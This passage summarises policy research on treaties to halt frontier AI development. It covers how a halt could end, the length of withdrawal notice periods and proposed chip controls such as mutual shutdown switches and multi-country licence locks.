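A country deciding whether to accept a halt will want to know how the halt could end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Their exit provisions mostly cover what happens when one member wants to leave.

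Finke looks for a condition for ending the halt that tracks the real level of risk and that everyone can recognise when it has been met, but these aims conflict. A fixed expiry date is clear, but AI may be no safer by then, and developers could use the time to prepare to race. A panel of experts could judge the risk more accurately, but governments might dispute its verdict or resent its power. Companies with money at stake would also try to satisfy the wording of any condition, whether or not the danger had passed.

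Finke recommends a fixed first period for the halt and a new organisation, set up at the start, to specify the conditions for resuming development once the period ended. Countries could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about that long. If a country outside the treaty began to build one, members would have time to leave and stay ahead of it.

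The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues instead requires a year's notice, during which the departing country must give up or permanently disable its large chip clusters. That would lengthen its breakout time considerably, but only if it complied. A country that expelled the inspectors and kept 100,000 H100s could pass the cap the same day. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger precautions, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips, or locks that stop a chip from working unless several countries keep renewing its licence. Finke assumes that governments will not have such controls, and warns that a treaty with no acceptable way out makes violations more likely.
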